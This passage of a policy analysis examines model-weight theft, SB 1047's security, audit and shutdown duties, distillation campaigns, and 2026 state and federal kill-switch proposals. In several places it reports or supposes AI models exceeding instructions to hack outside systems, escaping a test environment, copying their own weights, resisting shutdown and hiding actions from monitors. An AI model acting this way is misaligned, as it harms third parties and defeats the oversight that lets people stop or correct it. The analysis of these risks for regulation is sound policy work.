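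In April 2026, a group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model but did not get a copy, so Anthropic could still shut them out. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* notes that Anthropic was investigating claims of unauthorized access to the model, which it had offered only to selected companies. techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that the group guessed the model's online address, using information from a breach at Mercor, a supplier of training data, and access that one member had through contract work.

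Apart from the two early leaks, no weights are publicly known to have been taken in any of these cases. One explanation is that companies guard their weights much better than their messages and sales records, which would count against the claim that they protect weights too little. But the most skilled thieves are also the least likely to appear in a list of public incidents. RAND noted that most advanced persistent threats go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

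The incidents show that outsiders and employees repeatedly reach the areas around the weights, which matters because a theft usually takes several steps. Stolen messages, for example, can reveal which employees have access and how the systems fit together. RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if it did not reach them. The evidence that developers protect too little is therefore indirect, consisting of these partial intrusions, expert opinion about state attackers, and an economic argument.

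### Why a developer loses less than the country

A cost-conscious company spends on security until another dollar would reduce its expected losses by less than a dollar, but it counts only its own losses. After a theft, the developer still has its model and its customers. It may lose some sales if the thief sells a competing service, and some of its reputation if the theft becomes known. A foreign intelligence service might sell nothing and keep the theft secret. It could use the model to find weaknesses in another country's power grid, and people who lost power in a resulting attack could not easily prove a claim against the developer.

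Suppose that Larkspur AI, the invented company, faces a 10% chance each year that someone will steal its newest model. A theft would cost Larkspur $2 billion and the rest of the country $18 billion. Better defences would cost Larkspur $150 million a year and cut the chance to 5%. This would save Larkspur an expected $100 million a year, which is less than the defences cost. It would save the country as a whole, including Larkspur, an expected $1 billion a year. Larkspur's managers could therefore turn the defences down even if they were careful and patriotic and had calculated correctly.

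RAND drew the same distinction between the long-standing commercial motive for securing models and a newer one, protecting the public's security and interests. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that developers bear only part of the harm their models could cause. Economists call the part that falls on others an externality, and it is a standard reason for regulating pollution or requiring safety equipment.

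Competition discourages developers from strengthening their security. RAND expected SL4 to require companies to give up significantly more productivity and convenience than lower levels do. A developer that accepts those losses alone will fall behind its rivals, and a thief can steal from one of them instead. Google DeepMind has said that such measures protect society only if every relevant company takes them. A common legal duty would remove the disadvantage among the companies it covers, but not against competitors abroad.

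The argument shows that companies will tend to spend too little on security, but not by how much. Nobody has measured the national loss from a stolen model, and the $18 billion in the example is made up. Developers also have strong private motives to prevent theft, since investors have put enormous sums into models that a thief could copy in days or weeks. Those motives might be enough if a theft would do the country little harm beyond the developer's own loss, which depends on how much a foreign government would gain.

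### Open models and copying through outputs

A sceptic may doubt that an attacker would gain much by breaking into a data centre to steal weights, since the attacker could instead download a model that is nearly as good or train one on the best models' answers.

Downloading an open-weight model, one whose weights have been publicly released, has become a real alternative to stealing a closed one. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight models. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reported in October that, according to researchers, China's embrace of such models was closing its capability gap with the United States. On this view, stealing a leading closed model gives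 the thief a lead of only months.

The other alternative is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to large numbers of questions. The weights never leave the developer's servers, so this is not weight theft, but RAND included it among its 38 methods because its study also covered imitating a model. Just Security, an online journal on law and security, describes what American developers disclosed in February 2026. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough that a single account might look like a busy customer's. OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

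In September 2026 the NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory on these campaigns with the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the six companies they accused: the three that Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024. CyberScoop quotes them as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development strategy.

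If the agencies are right, China obtains American capabilities mainly by querying the models, not by stealing their weights. A law requiring developers to secure their weights would not prevent this. To stop it, developers have to check who their customers are and watch for suspicious patterns of queries. RAND's SL3 includes some such measures, including monitoring for malicious queries and limiting how much any one account can use a model.

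But the alternatives to theft have limits. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum that those who distill American models cannot reproduce their full capabilities and instead make similar models to sell for less. Kratsios was raising the alarm about distillation and had no reason to play down its results, which makes his admission more credible. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model and can query it without limit or fear of losing an account, which also makes distillation easier.

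The alternatives also work only for models that outsiders can reach. Nobody can download a closed model or collect answers from one that its developer has not released. Developers may withhold a new model for months, or offer it to a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Comparisons between open and closed models usually cover released models, so they understate what a thief could gain from a developer's most advanced unreleased model.

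A lead of a few months can matter a great deal for some uses. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, its developer can let software makers fix those flaws before others have a similar tool. A thief who gets the model on its first day can attack before the repairs are finished. A foreign state would gain little from the same head start if the new model is mainly better at writing marketing copy.

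The availability of easier methods may also help explain why there are no known thefts of weights. A company that can learn most of what it wants by distilling a model through fake accounts has little reason to attempt a difficult theft. That could change if American developers get better at blocking distillation, as their government wants, because rivals would then have more reason to steal the weights themselves.

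Theft of model weights harms national security, but the harm varies by model. It is greatest when a new model has dangerous abilities that no open model yet has, and it shrinks as open models catch up. A duty to protect weights would therefore help most before open models catch up. That period starts when the weights first become useful during training, often long before the public hears of the model.

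## What SB 1047 required developers to do against theft

In the enrolled text of SB 1047, the final version that the California Legislature sent to Newsom, section 22603(a)(1) required developers to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before they began training a model. The duty would therefore have covered the months when a company holds valuable weights for a model it has not yet released. The protections had to guard against unauthorized access to the model, misuse of it and unsafe changes to it after training. They also had to suit the model's risks, including the risk from advanced persistent threats.

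### The wording of the duty

Administrative protections are rules about people, such as a requirement that two employees approve any access to the weights. Technical protections use software and hardware, such as encryption or a limit on how fast data can leave a server. Physical protections include locks, guards and searches. Guarding against the methods of theft that RAND lists takes all three kinds, so a company that bought excellent software but let contractors move unsupervised through its data centre would probably have broken the law.

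The bill required developers to match the protections to "the risks associated with the covered model". This is sensible because the harm from a theft varies so much between models. But before training, a developer can only estimate a model's capabilities, based on its size and on earlier models. The bill partly dealt with this by making developers re-evaluate their protections every year. That is slow for a field in which open models can catch up with the best closed ones in less than a year.

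The duty applied to the model and to every "covered model derivative" that the developer controlled. Derivatives included exact copies, so even a forgotten backup on an old server needed protection. The duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control. This limit matters because the two known leaks of weights, from Meta and Mistral, both began with copies that the developer had given to outsiders. The bill did not define control, so a court would have had to decide whether a company that lends weights to a partner under a strict contract still controls them. Another provision might have filled the gap, because it required reasonable care to adopt "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks and was not limited to copies the developer controlled.

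Section 22603(a)(1) does not mention theft, although an earlier draft did. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, contains a marked-up text in which the committee removed a phrase about preventing "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, or inadvertent release or escape" of the weights. The deletion probably changed little, because someone who breaks in and copies the weights has gained unauthorized access.

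An engineer who has permission to read the weights and copies them for a foreign employer is a harder case. The state would have had to argue that the copying was "misuse" of the model. The company's lawyers could have replied that the bill's definition of a safety incident lists theft separately, so the legislature would have named theft here too if it had meant to include it. But the bill also told courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and its supporters took it to cover theft. Their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes the duty as adopting controls "to prevent model theft and misuse".

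The duty's final phrase, "including from advanced persistent threats," brought in foreign intelligence services. The phrase describes the risks a developer had to consider when choosing its protections, so the bill did not require those protections to defeat every such attacker. Still, a company could not prepare only for criminals and leave foreign spies to the federal government. This part of the bill best fits Weber's argument about theft by adversaries.

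### Protocol, audits and reports

Outsiders cannot judge a company's defences by looking at its products, so the bill added several ways to check them. It required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training, explaining in detail how it would meet all its obligations, including those on security. The protocol had to be specific enough for a third party to tell whether the company had followed it. A rule that no employee acting alone may copy the weights would have been specific enough, but a statement that the company takes security seriously would not. The bill also required the developer to follow the protocol as written, make senior staff responsible for compliance, and review the protocol each year in light of the model's new capabilities and the industry's best practices.

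The public would have seen a redacted version of the protocol. Companies could have removed anything they reasonably needed to hide to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information, which would often have included details of their defences. The Attorney General could have requested the full text. Before the August amendments, the bill would have required developers to send the full protocol to the Frontier Model Division without being asked, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors. Calvin expected the outside auditors to stop companies from redacting too much.

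Those audits would have taken place every year from January 2026. The auditor could see unredacted material and had to assess the company's compliance, list any failures and evaluate its internal controls. The June draft would have started audits in 2028 and barred developers from releasing a covered model without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor. The final bill dropped the accreditation and the certificate, so a bad audit would not by itself have stopped a release.

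California's regulations on how to conduct the audits were not due until January 2027, a year after the audits were to begin. The first auditors would have had to rely on their profession's best practices, and the field still lacked settled protocols for auditing AI security in 2026. The cost looked modest. *Guide to SB 1047*, a close reading by thezvi, who supported the bill, cites a lightly traded prediction market that gave an 81% chance that an audit would be available for less than $500,000. That is half a percent of the $100 million in computing power that a model had to use before the bill covered it.

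The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, also had to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the Attorney General. The signer had to assess how much harm the model could do and whether the protocol might be inadequate, and describe how they had checked compliance. The first statement was due within 30 days of the model's release or its first use for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. A model still in training therefore needed no statement, even though it might be the one spies most wanted. For such models, the Attorney General would have had to rely on the protocol, the audit and the company's own staff.

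If the weights were stolen, the developer would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General, which thezvi describes as the standard deadline for reporting a cybersecurity incident. This requirement would have applied only if the theft "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", and the developer would have made the first judgement about that. Test results would have helped to show whether the theft of a fully tested model met this standard, but a company reluctant to report the theft of a half-trained model could have said that it had no evidence of danger.

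This reporting duty was narrow. Even if the bill had been in force and had covered the models concerned, OpenAI would probably not have had to report the 2023 break-in to its messaging system, because the hacker took no weights. The same is true of Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic's business systems in 2026. The people who reached Anthropic's Mythos model without permission could use it but did not get the weights, so that incident would probably have fallen outside the definition too. A "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" also counted as an incident, but again only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

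The Attorney General would therefore have heard about the completed theft of a dangerous model, but seldom about the smaller break-ins that can lead to such a theft. Other developers might have heard about neither, because the final bill had no equivalent to the June draft's requirement that the Frontier Model Division publish anonymized incident reports, from which companies could have learned how thieves got in.

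Employees could have filled some of these gaps, since they know more about a company's defences than outsiders do. Under the bill, developers and their contractors could not stop an employee from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish one who did. The employee needed only reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks, and to corporate officers. Developers also had to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who used it. An engineer who noticed that interns could download the weights could have warned the state before anyone stole them. No such law protected OpenAI employees who thought the company's security was inadequate when it told staff about the 2023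 breach but did not tell the FBI.

### What a violation would have cost

If Larkspur AI, the invented company, had used $200 million of computing power to train its newest model, the Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty of up to 10% of that sum, or $20 million, for a first violation and up to 30%, or $60 million, for a later one. Larkspur's spending on wages and data would not have counted. For comparison, Anthropic spent more than $20 million on computing and infrastructure every five hours, on average, in the third quarter of 2026.

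Penalties of this size would not have changed Larkspur's decision in the earlier example. Larkspur comes out $50 million ahead by leaving its defences weak and accepting a 10% chance of theft each year. If a court would fine it $20 million for any theft that happened without the better defences, buying them would avoid an expected fine of $2 million a year (10% of $20 million). With the $60 million fine, buying them would avoid $6 million a year. The fine would have to reach $500 million before the better defences paid for themselves.

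The bill also let the Attorney General seek monetary damages, including punitive damages, and these might have reached that level after a catastrophe. But someone would have had to prove that the stolen model contributed to the harm, and a foreign intelligence service that uses a model in secret leaves little evidence.

Under the August amendments, the state could seek the penalty only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or "theft or misappropriation of property", or amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. It is unclear whether theft of the weights themselves would have been enough.

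The wording suggests that theft of a developer's own weights would count as theft of property under the penalty clause. Weights are valuable and secret, and the bill's definition of a safety incident uses the words "theft" and "misappropriation" for them. The penalty clause limits bodily harm to harm to "another human", but it does not say that stolen property must belong to someone other than the developer.

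The clause's history suggests the opposite reading. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors* quotes an earlier draft with almost the same list, but there the list describes what "a covered model" has caused. The drafters apparently had in mind theft committed by a model rather than theft of the model itself. It would also be unusual to fine a company for having its own property stolen, although the fine would really be for poor security that endangered everyone else.

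The wording is probably the better guide, since the drafters changed the subject of the clause from the model to the violation. But Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide. If the Attorney General had lost this argument, a penalty would have required proof of actual harm or imminent danger. Such proof would have been feasible for a model that had helped with weapons design in tests, but difficult for most others.

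Before any theft, the state's main remedy was an injunction, a court order that could have required Larkspur to repair its defences. A court could also have declared that the defences broke the law. According to Calvin, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a standard that is "high but reachable when truly necessary". thezvi also calls it a high bar. The theft of weights fits the idea of irreparable injury unusually well, because nobody can take back a copied file. Proving that the defences were too weak would have been harder. Testimony from an engineer would have been good evidence, as would an audit report that listed the same unrepaired fault two years in a row.

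The June draft, by contrast, allowed injunctions only after harm or in the face of imminent danger, but put no such condition on civil penalties. An auditor's finding could therefore have led to a fine in every year that a weakness lasted. From the second year, the fine could have reached at least $60 million, more than the $50 million that Larkspur gains by leaving its defences weak. The August amendments made it easier to order a careless company to improve, but removed the financial threat most likely to make it improve without an order.

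### The objection about state attackers

The post on the Effective Altruism Forum called the reference to advanced persistent threats the bill's biggest flaw. Its author argued that no company can shut out "a patient and dedicated adversary", because software has flaws and people make mistakes. An AI company would face heavy penalties for a failure it could not have avoided, while the security firms whose products had failed would pay nothing, since their licence terms limit their liability. The author wanted federal regulation of software vendors to come first.

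The post quotes a draft in which the security duty did not yet include the word "reasonable". The Assembly's text of 19 August almost certainly included it, since the word appears in the amended version that thezvi analysed, and LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists only one later set of amendments, on 22 August. LexBlog reports that those appeared to concern only the membership of the Board of Frontier Models. The objection was therefore already out of date on this point when the post said the bill was on its way to the governor.

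The main reply came from readers in the post's comments, one of whom observed that the penalty was for failing to implement protections, not for being the victim of an attack. This holds even for the older wording, which required "appropriate" protections, so a company that had them in place would have broken no rule if a thief got through anyway. The word "reasonable" made this plainer. The legal blog Inside Global Tech summarised the final duty as having protections "reasonably designed" to prevent unauthorized access, which is a test of the design, not the outcome.

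The author answered that after a breach, investigators would almost certainly blame the AI company. That worry is fair, because any defence looks weaker once someone has beaten it. But the bill would have required courts to consider the quality of the company's protocol and how faithfully the company had followed it, so a sound protocol and a clean audit from before the theft would have been valuable evidence for a careful company.

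The author also pointed out that the auditing firm would make an ideal target for spies, since few employees would hesitate to open an attachment from their own auditor. This criticism still applies after the change in wording, because auditors would have held unredacted descriptions of a developer's defences. The bill set no security standard for auditors, though the state could have added one in its regulations.

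### How much protection the duty would have added

The case for a state law assumes that a legal duty would improve protection. Developers already had a general duty to take reasonable care, as the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* acknowledges, and people harmed by their negligence could sue them. But those people had to prove an injury, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General act on the poor security itself.

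SB 1047's reasonable care standard would also have counted the public's losses. Reasonable care, as thezvi notes, balances costs against benefits, including safety for other people. In Larkspur's case, the better defences save the country several times what they cost. A court that accepted this estimate would have found it unreasonable to do without them, even though they cost Larkspur more than they save it. This would in principle correct the problem that a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft, but nobody has reliable figures, and each side would have hired experts to supply its own.

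The bill did not mention RAND's security levels, and its supporters stressed in their summary that it did not prescribe how to achieve adequate cybersecurity. Which level courts would have considered "reasonable" is therefore a guess. They would probably have expected at least SL2, since its measures are close to standard industry practice. They could plausibly have required SL3 for a model with dangerous abilities, particularly after leading developers began to promise something similar in 2025.

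The phrase about advanced persistent threats suggests SL4, the first level meant to defend against state-sponsored groups. But RAND expected SL4 to reduce companies' productivity considerably, and according to Belfield, no developer had reached even SL3 when the bill passed. A court might therefore have hesitated to call the whole industry unreasonable, and it could hardly have required SL5, which RAND had described as not yet possible.

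The bill gave courts a further reason to hesitate by requiring them, when judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, to consider whether its protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with comparably powerful models. The August version added this requirement; in the June version, the comparison was only one of the factors for the Frontier Model Division to consider when drafting model jury instructions. The danger is that if every leading developer saves money by staying at SL2, each can point to the others as proof that SL2 is reasonable.

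The bill limited this danger by calling the comparison relevant "but not conclusive". It also required courts to consider how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed its model's risks. American judges have long accepted that an entire industry can be careless. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable because its tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though such radios were not standard in the industry. The Attorney General could have made the same argument about AI companies and added that the law expressly required them to consider state attackers.

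Once companies' practices diverged, the comparison would have put real pressure on those that lagged behind. Bengio and colleagues found that by early 2026 some developers had made commitments that correspond to SL3, while others had made none in public. The bill would have forced developers in the second group to publish protocols that looked inferior to those of the first. It would have put much less pressure on the leaders, whose models foreign services presumably want most.

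An early draft of SB 1047 would have required developers to implement official guidance and industry best practices, but after June they only had to consider them, which thezvi calls "a weak standard". The Government Operations Agency still had to issue guidance by January 2027, which could have spelled out the security duty in more detail. The Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, had to approve the guidance, which also had to be consistent with what NIST and the U.S. AI Safety Institute had published. Within those limits, the agency could have recommended SL3 for some models and SL4 for the most dangerous. A developer could have ignored the recommendation, but after a theft it would have had to explain to a court why its weaker defences were reasonable.

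## The duty to be able to shut a model down

SB 1047 would also have required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model, according to the final text in AGORA. Opponents attacked this duty as a "kill switch". The bill failed, but by November 2026 Governor Newsom was promoting a stronger version of the duty, and two members of Congress had proposed giving the federal government the power to shut models down.

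### What had to stop

A full shutdown meant stopping the covered model, any training of it and every derivative the developer controlled, including retrained versions and copies combined with other software. To meet the duty, Larkspur AI, the invented company, would have needed a way to stop its public chatbot, the copies that business customers use through its servers, the versions its own engineers use and any training still under way.

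The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down "promptly" but did not say when they had to do so. Instead, each developer had to state its own conditions for a shutdown in its safety protocol. If Larkspur had promised in its protocol to shut down any model that attacked outside computers, it would have broken the law by letting such a model run. A company could have kept more freedom by writing narrow conditions, though its general duty to take reasonable care against critical harms would have limited how narrow they could be. The bill also did not define "promptly", and an hour might be quick enough to stop a training run but far too slow to stop a model in the middle of a cyberattack.

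Turning off a widely used model can itself do damage, for example if an electricity company has built its operations around it. The bill therefore required developers to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when shutting a model down, although they could still go ahead. It defined such infrastructure as systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety "in the state". That plainly includes the grid that serves California, but probably not a military supply system in Virginia, unless its failure would also endanger Californians.

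SB 1047 placed a matching duty on companies that operate very large computing clusters. A cluster was large enough to count if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, which took tens of thousands of the best AI chips of 2024. At that speed it would reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. (Real training runs take longer, because chips don't work at their theoretical maximum.)

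When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to establish who the customer was, how it paid and why it wanted the computing power. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down whatever the customer was using to train or run models. The penalties were small compared with the cost of the customer's training run, which would have been more than $100 million. An operator faced at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations.

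The cluster duty would have created a second off switch outside the developer's company, which could help if the developer lost control of its own systems or refused to act. It was also the only part of the shutdown rules that could have affected a stolen copy, if the thief had rented a large part of a cluster that the bill covered. But running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a careful thief could have stayed below the level at which the operator had to ask questions. A foreign intelligence service could have used machines in its own country.

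### The "kill switch" exchange

Lofgren's objection to the "kill switch" would be strong if the duty covered openly released models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot shut down their copies, so the duty would in effect forbid open release.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener replied that the duty covered a model only while it was "in the developer's possession" and ended once the developer released it openly. He said he had drafted the provision to balance safety with support for open-source development.

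The final text supports him, though it refers to models that a developer "controls" rather than models it possesses. The two words have the same effect for an open release. They could differ for a copy on a business partner's computers that the developer can still switch off remotely, because the developer may well control that copy without possessing it in the ordinary sense.

Wiener's answer did not remove all of the bill's pressure on open developers. The bill had a separate rule against unreasonably risky releases, and a developer that cannot recall a dangerous model has more reason to fear breaking it. A cautious company might therefore have kept some models closed. But that pressure would have come from the release rule. Lofgren's complaint about the shutdown duty was mistaken, at least about the final text.

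### Who could have ordered a shutdown

Under the final bill, no California official could have ordered a shutdown on their own. The Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking the law and asked the court for "injunctive or declaratory relief", or for any other relief the court considered appropriate. An earlier draft had expressly mentioned a court-ordered shutdown.

Dropping those words probably did not remove the power, because a court can order a company to stop running a dangerous model through an injunction. But the earlier wording would have shown a judge that the legislature had considered so drastic an order and accepted it. Under the final text, the Attorney General would have had to persuade the judge that nothing milder would work.

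The Attorney General would still have needed to show a violation. If Larkspur had obeyed every rule and its model had misbehaved anyway, the court would have had no basis for an order. Even an urgent lawsuit can take days, while an automated cyberattack may be over in hours. In practice, the developer would have decided whether to shut the model down.

### What a shutdown can stop

The federal government has an interest in a working off switch because it has to defend the country against attacks on infrastructure, and such an attack could be running on an American company's servers.

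Suppose a customer asks Larkspur's newest model to test the customer's network. The model goes beyond its instructions and breaks into a firm that supplies control software to power stations. Larkspur's monitoring raises an alarm. The model needs Larkspur's servers for every step it takes, so the attack stops when the night engineer stops the servers. Federal agencies then have time to warn the power stations. Stopping the servers would work equally well against a foreign agent who was using the model for an attack through an account, although closing the account might be enough.

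A similar incident occurred in July 2026. According to a news report on the website of Congressman Ted Lieu (2026), OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stopping a model keeps it from doing further damage, but does not remove anything it has already planted or recover passwords it has taken.

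The company must also notice a problem before it can shut the model down. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents that worked to hack other companies, in some cases "undetected for months". A shutdown duty therefore needs good monitoring to go with it. SB 1047 had no separate monitoring requirement for this purpose, though a developer could have included one in its protocol.

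In the theft described earlier, a foreign intelligence service copies Larkspur's weights in March and Larkspur finds out in May. If Larkspur then carries out a full shutdown, its training run halts, its customers lose their service and its engineers lose their internal copies. The stolen copy keeps running abroad, because it does not depend on anything Larkspur controls.

The shutdown might even help the thief. If the model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, American companies lose a tool for finding and repairing those flaws, while the foreign service still has it. A full shutdown might not have helped in March, even if Larkspur had caught the thieves during the theft, because they were copying a stored file, which they can do whether or not the model is running. Larkspur would have needed to cut the network connection, which is a cybersecurity measure.

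The first kind of emergency can also turn into the second. A model that has broken out of its limits might copy its own weights to a computer elsewhere, and Larkspur's switch would not stop that copy. A shutdown duty is therefore much less useful without a duty to protect the weights, while protecting the weights is useful even if a company has no off switch. The shutdown duty adds little to Weber's argument about theft and more to Wiener's about the catastrophes a model might cause while its developer still holds it.

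### When a federal agency depends on the model

A shutdown could also harm national security directly. Suppose a defence agency uses Larkspur's model to translate intercepted messages, and Larkspur turns the model off because its protocol requires it or a California judge orders it to. The agency would lose its translation tool, perhaps during a crisis, and the company and the judge might not know what the agency was using it for.

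SB 1047's exception for strict conflicts with a federal contract partly dealt with this risk. If the defence agency's contract guaranteed uninterrupted service, Larkspur could have kept that service running while it shut down everything else. If the contract did not cover interruptions, there would have been no strict conflict, so the exception would probably not have helped. The exception also did not cover Larkspur's other customers just because a federal agency used the same model.

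Whether the agency lost service would have depended on how it got its access. A copy on the agency's own secure computers, outside Larkspur's control, would have kept running, but an agency with an ordinary business subscription, using the same servers as other customers, would have lost service when they did. Federal agencies could have reduced this risk by demanding their own copies or better contract terms, but only if they had known in advance that they needed them.

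An agency that cannot manage without one commercial model is vulnerable whatever California does. Anthropic disabled two of its models in June 2026 because of a federal order, and a developer may also withdraw a model for its own reasons. Still, a state that adds another way for a model to become unavailable should at least find out who relies on it. SB 1047 did not require a developer or a court to consult any federal agency before a shutdown.

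### California's second attempt

Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, when he signed Executive Order N-9-26. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. His veto message had left room for California to act alone if Congress did nothing. He now wrote that federal action was "unfortunately" not coming, and blamed the President and the leaders of Congress.

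The order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not yet require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), and it did not give anyone the power to shut down a model. California's Government Operations Agency had until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, in consultation with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and national experts. The agency had to assess whether a required "kill switch" was technically feasible and likely to work.

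The order improved on SB 1047 in one respect by proposing that an independent verification organisation, a private body that the state certifies to assess AI models, continually check that the switch works. SB 1047 would have relied on its yearly audit of the developer's compliance. Frequent testing makes sense for a control that a company hopes never to use, particularly when the company keeps changing the model and the servers that run it.

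The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) introduced the four advisers Newsom had named five days earlier: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on AI alignment and legal systems; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Three of the four had worked for the federal government, but the announcement did not describe any of them as a specialist in computer security or weapons. OpenAI's 2024 point about federal expertise matters more for an emergency shutdown than for a cybersecurity rule, because in an emergency someone has to judge very quickly how dangerous a model is.

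The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. Companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during and after training, and gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. None of these headline proposals concerned the theft of weights.

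Under SB 1047 the developer would have decided when to shut a model down, unless a court found a violation. Newsom's plan would let the state decide, even if the developer had followed every rule. The governor's summary does not name the official who would give the order or describe the evidence that would justify it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticised this vagueness and warned that whoever holds such authority would have to work out the criteria under pressure.

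The plan would also increase the danger to federal users. An official in Sacramento who can stop a model at once may not know that a defence agency is using it. Any bill based on the recommendations would need an exception for federal contracts like the one in SB 1047, and preferably a rule requiring the state to contact Washington first. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, so the legislature may soon have to decide these details.

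### The Homeland Security bill

Congress already had its own proposal, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July. This was only days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, according to Rozen's *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026). The bill would give federal officials the decision to shut a model down.

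| Proposal | Who could order a shutdown | What would justify the order |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | A court, at the request of California's Attorney General | The developer has broken the law |
| California's recommendations (November 2026) | The state | An emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A "covered incident" has occurred |

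The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. A covered incident could be behaviour unintended by the developer or operator that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. It could also be interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, or a "loss-of-control scenario" in which the model pursues a goal nobody intended.

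Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the power as one for systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill's definition would also cover a model that hid one harmless action from a monitor. The Secretary could then issue an order, but it would have to be proportionate, and the bill lists milder measures than a full shutdown, such as suspending particular accounts. The rules under the bill could also provide for slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. These options are better than SB 1047's full shutdown for a model that hospitals or federal agencies depend on.

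A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, as much as Larkspur would have faced in total for a first violation of SB 1047.

The federal bill would apply only to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. It sets no minimum number of operations, so efficient training would not exempt a model as it could have under SB 1047. A company must also offer the model to outsiders to be covered, so Larkspur's unreleased models might fall outside the bill, although the Secretary could revise the definitions every year. The bill excludes incidents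 during structured testing. OpenAI's models were in a security test when they escaped, so its lawyers could have argued that the bill did not cover the incident that preceded it. The government's better answer would have been that the test effectively ended once the models were breaking into another company.

Lieu and Moran's bill does little about theft. The Secretary can act if a model gains unauthorized access to its own weights, but a spy copying them is not by itself a covered incident. After an order, the company must preserve the weights, presumably so that investigators can study them. The bill does not require the company to secure them, even though a preserved copy of a dangerous model is still worth stealing.

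The bill would therefore complement a state protection duty rather than replace it. It has no clause displacing or expressly preserving state AI laws. It overrides only state public records laws, so that nobody can use them to obtain confidential information companies have given to Homeland Security. A developer could satisfy both California and the federal government with one set of shutdown controls. California could also cover models still in training and companies that earn too little for the federal bill to apply.

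The two governments could still disagree in an emergency. California might order Larkspur to stop a model completely, while Homeland Security might want only to slow it down because federal agencies were using it. The bill gives the Secretary no express power to make a company keep a model running, so Larkspur could obey both orders by stopping the model, and the federal agencies would lose access to it. A court might find that the federal decision took priority, but Congress could avoid the uncertainty by stating which order a company must follow.

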